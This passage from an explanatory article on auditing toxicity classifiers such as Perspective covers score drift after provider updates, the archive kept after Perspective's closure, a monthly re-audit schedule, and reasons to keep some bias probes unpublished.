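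Paired probes can't replace those labels, because a group's name may raise the scores of abusive comments by less than it raises the scores of harmless ones. For example, if "deaf" raises the score of harmless comments by 0.06, raising the threshold for comments about deafness from 0.7 to 0.76 could let extra abuse through. People could also add the word "deaf" to an insult to get the more lenient threshold.

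### Why an audit expires

Scores can change a great deal without any change to the texts. The earlier example of rescored prompts comes from *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023), which used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. The number labelled toxic fell by 46%, from 21,744 in the published scores of September 2020 to 11,676 in the paper's own scores of February 2023. The paper incorrectly reports the fall as 49%.

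Results can go out of date within months. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the texts used in HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text. HELM had been running for only about six months, but 24 of the models changed rank, and one moved from 35th to 23rd.

Jigsaw had warned that it could not announce every update to Perspective, and the model had no public version number for researchers to cite. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recorded the time of each query. If an audit report gives only the name Perspective, readers cannot tell which version was tested.

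Pozzobon and colleagues did not compare groups, so their work doesn't show whether bias grew or shrank. But even an equal fall in all scores can change an audit's result. Suppose a comment scores 0.74 with "deaf" and 0.68 with "French", and an update lowers both scores by 0.10. The gap is still 0.06, but both scores are now below a threshold of 0.7, so the pair no longer flips. An auditor who looked only at flips would think the classifier had become fairer, although it might be missing more abuse of every kind.

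The same problem arises when a provider changes the model behind a fixed name, as with OpenAI's "latest" option. If the provider offers dated versions, the site should request one by name and test its replacement before switching.

### What remains after Perspective closes

After Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to repeat an audit of it or send it new probes. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026. The archive contains six scores for each text, including toxicity, insult and identity attack, but not the texts themselves, which users have to get from the original datasets. Some posts may no longer be available.

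The archive covers the HateCheck sentences, about 89,000 of Jigsaw's template sentences and nearly two million records from Civil Comments. An auditor can run a replacement classifier on the same texts and compare its gaps and flips with Perspective's. But Perspective's scores aren't ground truth, so a difference between the two classifiers doesn't show which one is wrong. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparison.

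The archive also can't show how Perspective would have scored a forum's own comments or comments about a group missing from the datasets. A site that still uses Perspective should score its own probes before the service closes and save the texts with their scores. The replacement classifier will need a full audit, because findings about Perspective don't apply to a different model.

### A schedule for repeat audits

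For benchmarks like HELM, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever someone adds a language model, and rescoring everything if the results have changed. A site can adapt this into a monthly check:

1. Choose 50 seeds from the full audit, 30 harmless and 20 hostile. Make eight versions of each, one for each of six groups, one with a comparison term and one with no group term.
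2. Save the exact texts and send all 400 to the classifier twice on the first day, to see how much the scores vary by themselves.
3. Send the same texts every month with the same settings. At OpenAI's 2024 rate limit, this takes 16 seconds.
4. Compare each text's score and flag with its earlier results. If the scores change by more than they did on the first day, the provider has probably changed the model.
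5. Repeat the full audit if more than four of the 400 decisions change, or if any group's average gap moves by more than the smallest difference the site cares about.

The limit of four decisions is a suggestion, and a site that removes comments automatically may want a stricter one. The site should also repeat the full audit when the provider announces a new model, when the site changes its threshold or rules, or when it opens a section in another language. Repeated complaints from one group are another good reason to repeat it.

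Even if nothing triggers a repeat, the site should do a full audit once a year with fresh comments. An open-weight classifier stays the same, but people invent new insults and start using old words differently. Rerunning the 400 fixed texts can't reveal that, because their wording doesn't change.

### Why some probes should stay unpublished

If an auditor publishes every probe, a developer can train the next model on them, which will lower the flip rate on those sentences but perhaps not on others. The auditor can publish two-thirds of the seeds with all their versions and keep the rest for the next audit. All versions of a seed have to be published or held back together, because anyone who sees one can work out most of the others. Holding back a few identity terms also makes sense, since the masked model described above was no better than the ordinary one on terms outside its list.

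Suppose the flip rate was 9% on both the published and the unpublished probes. If a year later it is 2% on the published probes and 8% on the unpublished ones, the developer has probably fixed the published sentences without doing much about the underlying problem. If both rates have fallen to 2%, the improvement is more convincing.

Unpublished probes make the audit harder for readers to check. The auditor can let an independent person read the probes, and can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered them later. Testing a closed service also gives its provider the probes. Perspective users could request that a text not be stored, and Hartmann and colleagues did so for their archive. If a service has no such option, the auditor should write new probes for each full audit, because the provider may keep the old ones.
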